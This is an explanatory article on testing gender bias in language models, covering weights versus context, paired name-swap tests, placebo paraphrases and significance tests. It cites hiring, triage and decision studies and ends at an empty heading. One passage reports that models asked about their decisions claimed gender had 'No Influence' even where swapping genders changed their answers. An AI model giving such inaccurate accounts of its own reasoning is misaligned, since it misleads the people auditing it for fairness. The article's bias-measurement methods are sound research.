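# Whether gender bias in language model outputs comes from the model's weights or from its prompt and context, and how to test it

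## What does it mean for gender bias to come from the weights or from the context?

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to treat women and men differently where gender should make no difference, or to assume a gender that nobody stated. A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on its context, all the text it reads before it answers. Different people control the weights and the context, so anyone who wants to remove a bias has to know which one to change.

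A company that uses a model to screen job applicants might submit the same CV under a woman's name and a man's and get different ratings. It could then replace the model or rewrite the prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. In one example, an HR administrator applies as Mrs. Emily Walker and again as Mr. Ryan Allen, with the same work history, education and skills. Across 2,484 CVs treated this way, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries that were on average $899 higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in pronouns and a few descriptive words, such as "understanding" for her and "technical" for him, so the gap reflects all these differences together. The company can't tell from this figure alone whether GPT-4o-mini would produce the same gap with another recruiter prompt, or whether another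 model would produce it with the same prompt.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the weights, written θ, determine a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a context c and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

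P_θ(answer | c) = P_θ(y₁ | c) × P_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × P_θ(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

For the hiring assistant, c has four parts, so the quantity of interest is P_θ(answer | system prompt, retrieved text, memory, user message). The applicant's name is usually in the user message or the retrieved text. The random draw can make two runs of the same request come out differently, but it doesn't systematically favor women or men, so any systematic difference has to come through θ and c.

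The product also shows that the model's own words become context for the words after them. When a prompt asks for reasons before the verdict, the verdict follows different text than when the prompt asks for a plain yes or no. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking for reasons made their models between 15 and 40 percent less likely to hire a candidate at all.

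Training sets θ in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and human or automated preferences between answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI has fine-tuned its own on conversations in which the model plays one participant. A gender gap in the weights may come from either stage. A base model can learn from its training text to pair nurses with "she", and post-training may weaken that pairing, leave it unchanged or overcompensate for it. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest overcompensation as one reason their models preferred to hire women, though their experiment doesn't test this.

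Bias from documents used in training counts as coming from the weights, even though the documents are text. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave and states that its content directly shapes that behaviour through training. A rule trained this way reaches an answer through θ. The same rule pasted into a system prompt reaches it through c, and whoever pasted it can delete it in a minute. Most customers cannot change θ. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, quotes the maker of Jev, a commercial model, as stating that "the same weights serve every account". A gap that comes from those weights therefore reaches every customer, rather than staying with one company as a gap from its own prompt would.

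### The layers of context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling from a large-language model", which covers much more than what a user types.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system message | The company that made the model | The provider; often neither the deploying company nor the user |
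| Deployer's system prompt | The company that builds the product | The deployer; usually not the user |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Whoever wrote the documents; a program selects them | The deployer, and in some products the user |
| Memory | The model or the product, from earlier sessions | Varies by product |
| Earlier conversation | The user and the model | The user, though the product may have cut older parts from what the model reads |
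| User message | The user, or a program that pastes in a CV | The user |

OpenAI ranks the layers by authority. Its own system messages outrank the deployer's, the deployer's outrank the user's, and text from tools has no authority. The ranking determines which instruction takes precedence in a conflict, but low-ranking text can still change an answer. A CV or a page about company culture can change the probabilities without containing an instruction.

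Few people see the whole stack. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that deployers and outside developers can append instructions without seeing one another's, and that in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know the full text. They add that memory functions retain patterns of a user's behaviour across conversations, which can also bring information about gender into the context. When the hiring team talks about "the prompt", it may mean only the layer it wrote.

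### What counts as gender bias

A model shows gender bias if its outcome changes when only the gender cue (the name, pronoun or word that signals gender) changes. It also shows bias if it assumes a gender when the text gives none, or if it gives a stereotyped answer without evidence, for example by naming the woman when a question could refer to either of two people and a stereotype points to her.

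Havinga uses nearly this list to test six "decision models", which return a choice with a probability instead of prose. When asked who wrote a child's phrase with no gender cue, without a "can't tell" option, two of the six returned "girl" in 85 and 82 percent of cases. With the same weights, the model at 85 percent, Cloudflare's clef-flash, returned "can't tell" for every one of those phrases once that option was added.

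Under this definition, gender bias can favour either women or men. In decisions about loans, visas and the like, five of Havinga's six models favoured women over men, with an average probability of a yes at most 1.5 percentage points higher for women. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men.

Neumann and colleagues call harm allocative when a model's answers lead to an unequal distribution of resources, and representational when the answers reflect or reinforce stereotypes about a group. A lower salary estimate is an allocative harm. The recommendations that Keita and colleagues collected show representational harm, with more words of warmth and fewer words of agency (drive and independence) for the female versions. Much of that second difference followed the descriptive words that the researchers had put into the two versions, so a good part of it came from the context.

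Some differences between a model's answers for men and women are correct. For example, a question about cervical screening calls for a different answer for a woman than for most men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example, the American military draft, which applies only to men. It also reports that Claude wrongly said military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The paper separates questions of fact, where the right answer may differ by group, from questions of value, where test designers have to state the value they are assuming. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks it reviews, 32 rest on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. That assumption is reasonable for two identical CVs but not for the draft, so a model that passes every such test may still be ignoring gender where it matters.

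*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the usual explanation for these failures. It proposes that models often can recognise the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In support of this, it reports that across ten models and four benchmarks, having the model identify relevant differences before deciding worked significantly better than one-step questioning. If this explanation is right, the ability was already in the weights, and the form of the question determined whether it showed.

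### The gender gap

Let s be the number the team cares about, such as a salary, a rating, or 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. Keep the model θ and the rest of the context c fixed. The gender gap is then

G(θ, c) = average s for inputs marked as a woman's − average s for the same inputs marked as a man's

A paired-input test estimates this gap, G, by sending each input twice and changing only the cue. If a higher s is better for the applicant, a positive G favours women. For the recruiter in the opening case, G is −899 dollars, treating the whole bundle of cues as the gender cue.

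The gap depends on the weights θ. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compares ten models, released between April 2025 and June 2026, on the same two tasks. Most showed some asymmetry, but the favoured gender and the strength of the asymmetry varied markedly between models.

It also depends on c, which includes the question. Gerszberg and colleagues gave identical CVs to older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Across the models, women were 14.46 percent more likely to get the job. But most of the models offered women less money, though the difference was under three cents on the dollar when the researchers pooled the industries. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have found a bias in only one direction.

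P_θ(answer | c) is defined only for a given context c, and an empty prompt is one more value of c, so taking the context away does not isolate the model's own gap. For a chat model, even an empty message arrives in a conversation format, and the provider may have added a system message that the tester cannot see. Experimenters' baselines usually contain more than that. The baseline prompt in the hiring study begins with a statement that the model is a hiring manager looking for the most qualified candidates.

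Near-empty prompts bring out differences between models. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal input with no topic and found that GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1 percent of its outputs and mathematics in 24.6 percent, while Llama's outputs were most often literary. Those preferences must come largely from the weights, because the input hardly favours any topic. However, the outputs often degenerated into repeated phrases, so near-empty prompts are a poor guide to how a model behaves when given a CV.

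The research term "intrinsic bias" calls for similar caution. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) defines it as stereotypical associations encoded in a model's representations or probabilities, independent of downstream tasks. Even if these associations are independent of the task, a researcher has to give the model a sentence to measure those probabilities, and that sentence is itself a context.

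### Three claims behind "it is in the weights"

Every measured gap involves both θ and c, so saying that a bias "is in the weights" is ambiguous. People use the phrase to make at least three different claims.

The default claim is that the gap appears under a minimal prompt c₀, meaning G(θ, c₀) is not zero. This claim is the easiest to check, but the hiring team learns little from it because its assistant does not run on a minimal prompt.

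The persistence claim is that the gap keeps its sign, and roughly its size, across a wide range of contexts. If it holds, rewording the prompt will probably not help and the team should look at other models. In Keita and colleagues' main comparison, all five models gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent, whether the prompt cast the model as a regular recruiter or as a senior HR expert. Those two roles are a narrow range of contexts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues more broadly that bias transfers strongly from a model into its prompted use. A contrast in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) counts against this argument. The paper finds a widespread pattern of higher scores for women in earlier work, but also a study in which ChatGPT's screening reproduced the gendered language of the job advertisements. A gap can look persistent because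 nobody has varied the part of the context that would reverse it.

The trigger claim is that the weights hold a tendency which only some contexts bring out. G(θ, c₀) may then be zero, and a team that tested with a simple prompt would have approved the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The models it tested showed very little bias when given simple prompts and an instruction against bias. When the researchers kept that instruction but added a company's name and culture page, or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The gender effects were generally smaller than the racial ones.

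The claim that context triggers a bias already in the weights is informative only when the triggering text gives no reason to treat women and men differently. Almost any model will treat them differently if the prompt orders it to, which wouldn't show that the bias was already in the weights. Karvonen and Marks checked one such reason by deleting the diversity language from the culture page of Meta, one of the companies they used, and the gap stayed at a similar size. When they edited the model's internal activations along directions that correlate with race and gender, the gaps typically fell below one percent. So the gap depended on something the weights compute about the candidate, even though the company's page was needed to bring it out.

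### What "it is in the context" means

The context makes a difference when changing it changes the gap while the model stays the same: G(θ, c₁) ≠ G(θ, c₂). In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had one Llama model write career plans for fictional students under two system prompts. The neutral prompt called for suggestions based only on experience and skills, and the biased prompt steered men and women towards stereotyped occupations. They measured the share of sentences with agentic language, which is language about goals, independence and achievement. Under the neutral prompt, the average for women was 0.019 below the average for men, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Under the biased prompt, it was 0.343 below. Nearly all of the change came from the plans for women, whose average fell from 0.591 to 0.288.

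A team with that second prompt should rewrite it before looking for another model. But the trigger claim also predicts a negligible gap in one context and a large one in another, so the size of the gaps isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. One way to distinguish them is to look at what the added text contains, since the biased prompt asked for stereotypes and Meta's culture page did not. Another is to try the same text on other models. If nearly all of them develop the gap, the text is the better explanation, and if only a few do, the better explanation is something about those models. Hossain and colleagues used a single model, so their result shows that a prompt can be enough to produce the gap in that model, but not whether the same is true of others.

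Often the bias will depend on both the weights and the context. When Keita and colleagues changed the role in the prompt from recruiter to senior HR expert, the gap grew in some models and shrank in others, so the effect of the role depended on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measuring it takes an experiment that varies models and prompts together.

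## How does a test that swaps names or gendered words work?

Social scientists originally developed the paired-input test to study employers. Riach and Rich, in *Correspondence Tests*, credit it to Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, who in 1969 answered job advertisements in England with pairs of fictitious applications. The applicants in a pair had equivalent education and experience but different names. Those with Anglo-Saxon names were twice as likely to get an interview as those with Indian names.

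Riach and Rich applied the method to sex discrimination in Melbourne in the 1980s. Employers invited men more often in two of the seven occupations, computer analyst programmer and gardener, and showed no significant preference in the other five. In a later English experiment, employers preferred men as engineers but invited women twice as often as men for posts as secretaries and trainee chartered accountants, so a test of one job would have missed most of these differences.

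An employer would notice receiving the same letter twice, so these researchers had to write two different letters and regularly swap the names between them. In a 2004 American study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used randomly assembled CVs instead of matched pairs. Applicants with white names needed about 10 CVs for each callback and those with African-American names about 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. A language model doesn't remember earlier calls unless the product adds memory, so a tester can send it the same text twice.

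### Seventy decisions put to Claude 2

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The researchers had a language model draft 96 templates for yes/no decisions about a person, and kept 70 after checking them by hand. The decisions range from returning a purchase to granting a visa or a kidney transplant, and "yes" is always the good outcome for the person. Filling each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories gave 9,450 questions. A second version used a name and pronouns to indicate race and gender instead of stating them.

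Each prompt ended partway through the assistant's reply, where the next word had to be "yes" or "no", so the researchers could read the probability of each word directly from the model. They computed p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) and converted it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They preferred log-odds because a probability of 95 percent has little room to rise, so a real preference would look small in percentage points. An increase of 1.0 in log-odds raises a probability from 50 to 73 percent.

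Claude 2 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not white than for a 60-year-old white man, and less likely for people over 60. For race and non-binary gender, the effects were smaller with names than with explicit labels. The size of the effects varied when the researchers rewrote the questions as bulleted lists, in emotional language or with spelling mistakes, but the general pattern held.

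They then added instructions against bias to the end of the question. In one, they told the model that discrimination in either direction would have "negative legal ramifications". In another, they asked it to imagine a version of the profile without any protected characteristics and make the same decision it would make for that version. Each of these two instructions reduced the average effect across gender, race and age to about 0.15 in log-odds. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. The researchers checked this because an instruction that turned every answer into "yes" would also remove the gap but make the model useless.

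These results are for a model from 2023, but other researchers have kept using the questions. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same questions in English and Dutch and again found a preference for women when the text stated gender explicitly.

### Building the pairs

The company from the previous section wants to know whether its hiring assistant treats women and men alike. It first has to choose a decision for which gender should be irrelevant and one answer is clearly better for the applicant. It also has to exclude cases where gender is relevant. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested models that assign urgency levels to emergency patients, and left 22 patients with complaints such as pregnancy or prostate problems out of the pairs. The company also needs borderline applicants, because an outstanding CV will get an interview under any name. Many of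 the 70 questions have the same weakness, since they drew a near-certain "yes" or "no" (*Discrimination by LLMs*).

The next step is to write a template with a slot for the gender cue. A simple program should fill the slot, because a language model may rewrite other words too. Tamkin and colleagues let a model fill their templates and smooth the grammar. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the text of their published questions varies systematically with the demographics, and that in some questions the person's pronouns change partway through. Five of the 70 scenarios also break the method's assumptions. When the texts vary like this, a difference in the answers may come from the wording around the cue. Comparing the two versions of each pair character by character before the test would reveal any unintended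 changes.

The gender cue can be a name, a pronoun or a label. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed the names from 300 real CVs and added the line "Gender: Female", the line "Gender: Male" or nothing. They avoided names because a name can also signal social background or nationality. Comparing the gendered versions with the neutral one shows whether a gap comes from a bonus for one gender or a penalty for the other. But few applicants write "Gender: Female" on a CV, so a company that receives names should test names as well.

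Everything except the swapped names or gendered words has to stay fixed, including the system prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. The version can change even when the product name doesn't. Havinga notes that applications calling "jev-latest" moved from version 1.13 of Jev to 1.14 without any change to their code. Between those versions, the share of "non-binary" answers about children's phrases with no gender cue fell from 66 to 47 percent.

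A test also needs to control for the order of the options and the serving software. Models can lean towards whichever option comes first, so Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, ran every question in both orders. Havinga found that one model's answer depended slightly on the previous request, because the server reused stored calculations. Clearing those calculations before each request made the answers repeat exactly.

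### Repeating and scoring the calls

Random sampling alone can change a model's answer. If a model outputs "yes" with probability p, two independent calls with the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent at p = 0.9. A tester should therefore send some requests twice, unchanged, to measure this noise floor. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that a tester should also compare every swap with a harmless rewording, and reports that studies of this kind have typically ignored such a baseline.

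A tester can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token each time. Some randomness may remain. When Young and Matthews sent 500 cases twice to Gemini-3-Flash at temperature zero, 0.4 percent of the answers changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature only to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. For example, a model that would recommend an interview 60 percent of the time at a higher temperature would recommend one every time at zero.

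Miller recommends using the token probabilities where the provider offers them, and otherwise averaging several answers to each question. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one answer, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

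A yes/no answer is easy to score, but a reference letter needs a judge, often another language model, which adds its own errors. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that also counted variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Since the judge may also score letters differently by gender, the tester should remove names and pronouns before the judge scores them.

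Asking a model whether gender affected its answer can't replace comparing its answers before and after the swap. When Liu and colleagues asked, models often answered "No Influence" for decisions that had changed when the genders were swapped.

### Measuring the difference

In a made-up example, the company sends each of 1,000 different CVs twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Both versions get an interview in 500 pairs, and neither does in 440. Only the woman gets one in 40 pairs, and only the man in 20. In total, women get 540 interviews and men get 520.

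| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (40 + 20) / 1,000 | 6% |
| Difference in means (the gender gap) | 54% − 52% | +2 points |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(0.54/0.46) − ln(0.52/0.48) | +0.08 |
| Directional ratio | 40 / 20 | 2 |

For yes/no answers, the gap equals the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the share of flips that favour women and the share that favour men. Here the gap is 6% × (2/3 − 1/3) = 2 points. With 30 flips each way, the flip rate would still be 6%, but the gap would be zero.

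Two models can change their decisions about equally often in a swap test but differ in how strongly they favour one gender. Liu and colleagues used scenarios in which a man and a woman propose rival decisions, then swapped who proposed which. Qwen3-14B changed its decision in 9.4 percent of the swaps and Llama3.1-8B in 9.7 percent. The changed decisions favoured the woman's proposal in 98.5 percent of cases for Qwen and 68.8 percent for Llama. The resulting gap in favour of women's proposals was 9.1 percentage points for Qwen and 3.7 for Llama.

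The emergency cases give a stronger reason not to rely on the flip rate alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency level in 12.0 percent of pairs, and gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Nemotron-3-Super changed its level in 43.8 percent of pairs, but its ratio was 0.92. Young and Matthews also ran a version without name, age or gender, which should leave two nearly identical texts in each pair. DeepSeek's answers still differed in 11.9 percent of pairs and Nemotron's in 63.5 percent. Most of the flips in these two models were therefore probably noise, although a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age. DeepSeek's ratio is the clearer sign of a gender effect, since it fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when those details were removed.

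Could chance alone explain the company's 40 against 20? McNemar's test answers this from the 60 flipped pairs, since the other 940 say nothing about direction. If gender made no difference on balance, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The expected count is 30, with a standard deviation of √60 / 2, or about 3.9. The observed 40 is about 2.6 standard deviations above that. The usual formula gives the square of this number:

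(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a hundred tests (p ≈ 0.01). The 95 percent interval for the gap is roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the company can be fairly sure of the gap's direction but not its size.

Pairing makes such a small gap detectable because the quality of the CV cancels out within each pair. If the company had compared 1,000 women's CVs with 1,000 unrelated men's CVs and found the same 54 and 52 percent, the standard error would have been 2.2 points instead of 0.8, and the gap would have looked like chance.

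A very large test can detect gaps that hardly matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on CV screening. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 points in favour of men. Gemma-4-31B's gap was only 0.18 points, in favour of women, but it was also statistically significant. A company should decide before testing how large a gap it would act on.

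### Counting scenarios and correcting for many tests

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. They would not be if the company had taken 50 CVs and tried each with 20 pairs of names. One borderline CV could then supply 20 of the 40 pairs that favoured only the woman, and without that CV the count would be 20 against 20. The company would have learned very little about its assistant beyond how it handles that CV.

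The same caution applies to the 70 decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues. Each comes in 45 combinations of age and race, which makes 3,150 pairs of a woman and a man, but the 45 pairs for each scenario share nearly all their text, so the sample size is 70. Repeated calls with the same CV don't add independent cases either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he treated questions about the same passage as related.

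A tester can handle this by averaging the woman-minus-man differences within each scenario and testing the averages. A sign-flip test randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each scenario's average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the overall result is at least as far from zero as the real one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a related method that resamples whole groups of related items.

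Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, at least one will give p < 0.05 about 64 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so Young and Matthews required p < 0.0025 for their 20 comparisons between models. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results, which suits a first search across many prompts.

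The company's p-value of 0.01 is good evidence if it planned only one test. If it tried 20 prompts and picked the one with the largest gap, the result fails the corrected threshold. The correction has to cover every test the company ran, including those it doesn't report.

### Six decision models

Havinga applied these methods in October 2026 to models that companies can buy or download to make automated decisions. The study gave the 70 decisions to Jev and five open models, and asked each time whether the answer to the question at the end of the text was yes. Havinga used the decision as the unit of analysis and applied a sign-flip test, with Holm's correction across 12 tests.

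| Model | Maker | Woman minus man, log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe AI | +0.050 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | +0.080 | 0.041 to 0.120 |
| clef-flash | Cloudflare | +0.097 | 0.055 to 0.139 |
| granite-switch | IBM | +0.082 | 0.054 to 0.109 |
| Kev | Jared Palmer | +0.058 | 0.038 to 0.078 |
| d1 | Liquid AI | +0.018 | 0.000 to 0.036 |

The first five gaps are statistically significant, and d1's is not. The gaps are small: an increase of 0.10 in log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 52.5 percent, and one of 90 percent to just under 91 percent. Non-binary people's advantage over men was similar to or larger than women's, reaching 0.21 for pplx-decider.

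An application usually acts on the top answer and ignores its probability. Swapping the man for a woman changed between 34 and 110 of the 3,150 top answers, or 1 to 3.5 percent, depending on the model. Most changes were to "yes", though pplx-decider's went in both directions and d1's were more often to "no". Jev also changed its top answer in 135 of 9,450 requests that Havinga repeated unchanged. A single changed answer from Jev may therefore be noise, but noise does not explain why the changes lean towards women.

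An application that acts only on the model's top answer can turn a slight preference into a large one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 49 percent for a man and 51 percent for a woman, the application rejects him and accepts her every time. At 80 and 82 percent it accepts both, so the preference doesn't affect the decisions. Using the top answer enlarges a preference when many cases lie close to the threshold and the preference always points the same way. In Havinga's clearest example, the children's phrases without a gender cue, Clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59 percent against "boy", but 89 percent of its top answers between the two were "girl".

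TypeSafe's documentation suggests acting only on confident answers, which for a yes/no question could mean a probability of at least 75 percent. In the decision task, this filter would catch nearly all the changed answers, because both answers were that confident in only one changed pair. It worked less well on ambiguous questions about two people, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The filter removed many answers that named someone, but the share of the remaining ones that followed the stereotype rose from 76 to 85 percent for granite-switch and from 81 to 100 percent for pplx-decider, though on only 16 remaining answers.

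The study's main weakness is its texts. Havinga used the explicit set of questions as published, in which other wording varies along with the demographics, so part of the measured gap may come from that wording. Five models from different makers showed a gap in the same direction, but they were all tested on the same flawed texts, so the consistent results don't rule this out. The study also used only one phrasing of the final question and did not test names.

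### What the test identifies

A careful paired test estimates G(θ, c), the effect of a particular cue in one model and one context. The estimate can depend on which cue is changed. When Young and Matthews changed both the name and the gender word, Gemini-3-Flash gave women the less urgent level 1.34 times as often as men. When they changed only the gender word, the ratio was 1.00, though they ran that version through a different server. DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57 when only the gender word changed.

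The test cannot show how much of a gap comes from the weights and how much from the context, because both versions of a pair use the same weights and the same surrounding text. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 favoured women on their questions, but they could only speculate about why. They suggested that the people who rated answers in training may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or that training against sexism and racism may have generalised too far. Their instructions against bias reduced the gap without changing the weights, which shows that context can suppress a gap but not that the original context created it.

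Havinga's moral questions raise the same difficulty. All six models rated harassing a man as more acceptable than harassing a woman when it would prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The largest gap was 2.76 points on a seven-point scale, for pplx-decider. When the question mentioned no apocalypse or other stake, the gap for harassment, abuse and torture was between −0.02 and +0.22 points. Adding the sentence about the apocalypse widened the gap, even though that sentence gives no reason to value women and men differently.

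## Does a changed answer show that gender caused the change?

A changed answer alone doesn't show that gender caused the change. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the wording of a text as well as the gender of the person in it, and language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. *Compared to What?* compares the two effects on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender was medically relevant. When the researchers swapped all the gendered words, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights answered 14.9 percent of the questions differently. When they left gender alone and reworded one sentence, it answered 14.1 percent differently.

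The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A researcher who ran only the gender swap might have reported that the patient's gender decides about one diagnosis in seven. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model, with 70 billion weights, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording. That difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect on the larger model, though rewording alone still produced about four fifths as many changes as the gender swap.

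In causal inference terms, a gender swap is a compound treatment because it changes both the gender and the words that express it. "The effect of gender" therefore has no single value until the tester specifies which words changed.

### A placebo for the gender swap

The rewording works like the placebo in a drug trial. Patients who take a sugar pill often improve, so researchers credit a drug only with the improvement beyond that. Measuring the noise floor is more like giving no pill, since it doesn't show how an edit affects the model's answers.

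The placebo edit has to be about as large as the swap. When the researchers paraphrased 5 percent of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 percent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60 percent, it changed 14 percent. A gender swap often alters only a few words, so comparing it with a complete rewrite would make it look harmless even if gender affected the answers.

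For each gender swap, the researchers counted the share of tokens it changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share. They asked again, up to 50 times, until the paraphrase's share was within half a percentage point of the swap's. One of the texts is a post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The swap changes one of its 58 tokens, the one that gives her gender. The matching paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

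For each text, they then compared how far the two edits moved the model's answer:

Δ = d(original, gender-swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

If gender matters no more than wording, Δ should average zero or less. A paired t-test tests whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. The distance d can be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

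Measuring the divergence between answer probabilities detects more than the flip rate because it includes changes that leave the top answer the same. If a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02. In the paper's simulations, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates missed, and it was especially useful when the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. However, it requires token probabilities, which some providers don't release, and it doesn't suit free-form text such as a reference letter.

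### Which gender effects survive the comparison

The paper applied this test to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions from an earlier study. That study had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. The re-analysis used two Llama 3.1 models and three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs a test or referral. It tested four changes to the descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, and making the language more colourful. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests, of which 5 were still significant after correction. All 5 came from colourful language in the smaller model, and none came from changing gender.

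In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answers to two of the three questions more than repeated sampling did, but no more than the paraphrase did. A tester who had compared the swap only with repeated sampling would have concluded that gender caused those two changes.

The placebo test can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. But with 100 patients, the test could miss a small effect. A paraphrase may also slightly alter the medical meaning and so change more answers than rewording alone would, making a real gender effect harder to detect. The MedPerturb result therefore shows that gender had no detectable effect beyond that of rewording, but it doesn't rule one out.

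Gender did have a detectable effect in a larger test with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession and recorded the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". They coded a swap to a woman as +1 and a swap to a man as −1, then fitted

change in log-odds = β × direction of swap + error

The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so making the person a woman moved the answer towards "nurse". A shift of 0.5 would lower a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent. But most answers were far from 50 percent, so in the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. Coding the direction of the swap also guards against the compound-treatment problem. If any edit to a biography made its subject seem less like a professor, swaps to men and swaps to women would both have that effect,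 and the effects would largely cancel in β.

The paper also revisited the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues, this time with Llama 3.1. Changing the man to a woman raised the average log-odds of a "yes" by 0.21 in the smaller model and 0.33 in the larger one. Neither result was significant compared with the effect of paraphrasing, nor was any other change of gender, race or age. But the test compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction, so it doesn't establish that the preference for women was only a reaction to wording. Paraphrases that raise half of the log-odds and lower the other half could produce changes as large as those from a gender swap that raises nearly all of them, but only the gender swap would shift the average. The result therefore casts more doubt on individual changed answers than on the average gap. The paper presents it as a re-analysis on different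 models, not as a contradiction of the original finding for Claude 2.

Checking the direction of a change doesn't fully rule out causes other than gender either. In a replication with GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, paraphrasing alone shifted the average probability of refusing a patient pain treatment in all 28 comparisons. A model may therefore respond differently to an edited text simply because it was edited. Filling one template twice, once for a woman and once for a man, is safer because neither version is an edit of the other.

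*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the MedPerturb study, compared models with physicians using 226,191 model responses and 7,356 physician judgements. Swapping or removing the patient's gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any question. It lowered the accuracy of three models by 2 to 3 points on average, but that of Qwen2.5-32B by 10 and DeepSeek-R1-32B by 15. These two models are clearly less stable than a physician, but the study had no paraphrase control to show that gender was the reason. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient needs a visit fell from 82.8 percent to 59.6 percent when the gender was swapped and to 59.5 percent when it was removed, which would also happen if the model reacted badly to any rewriting.

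### Five models in emergency triage

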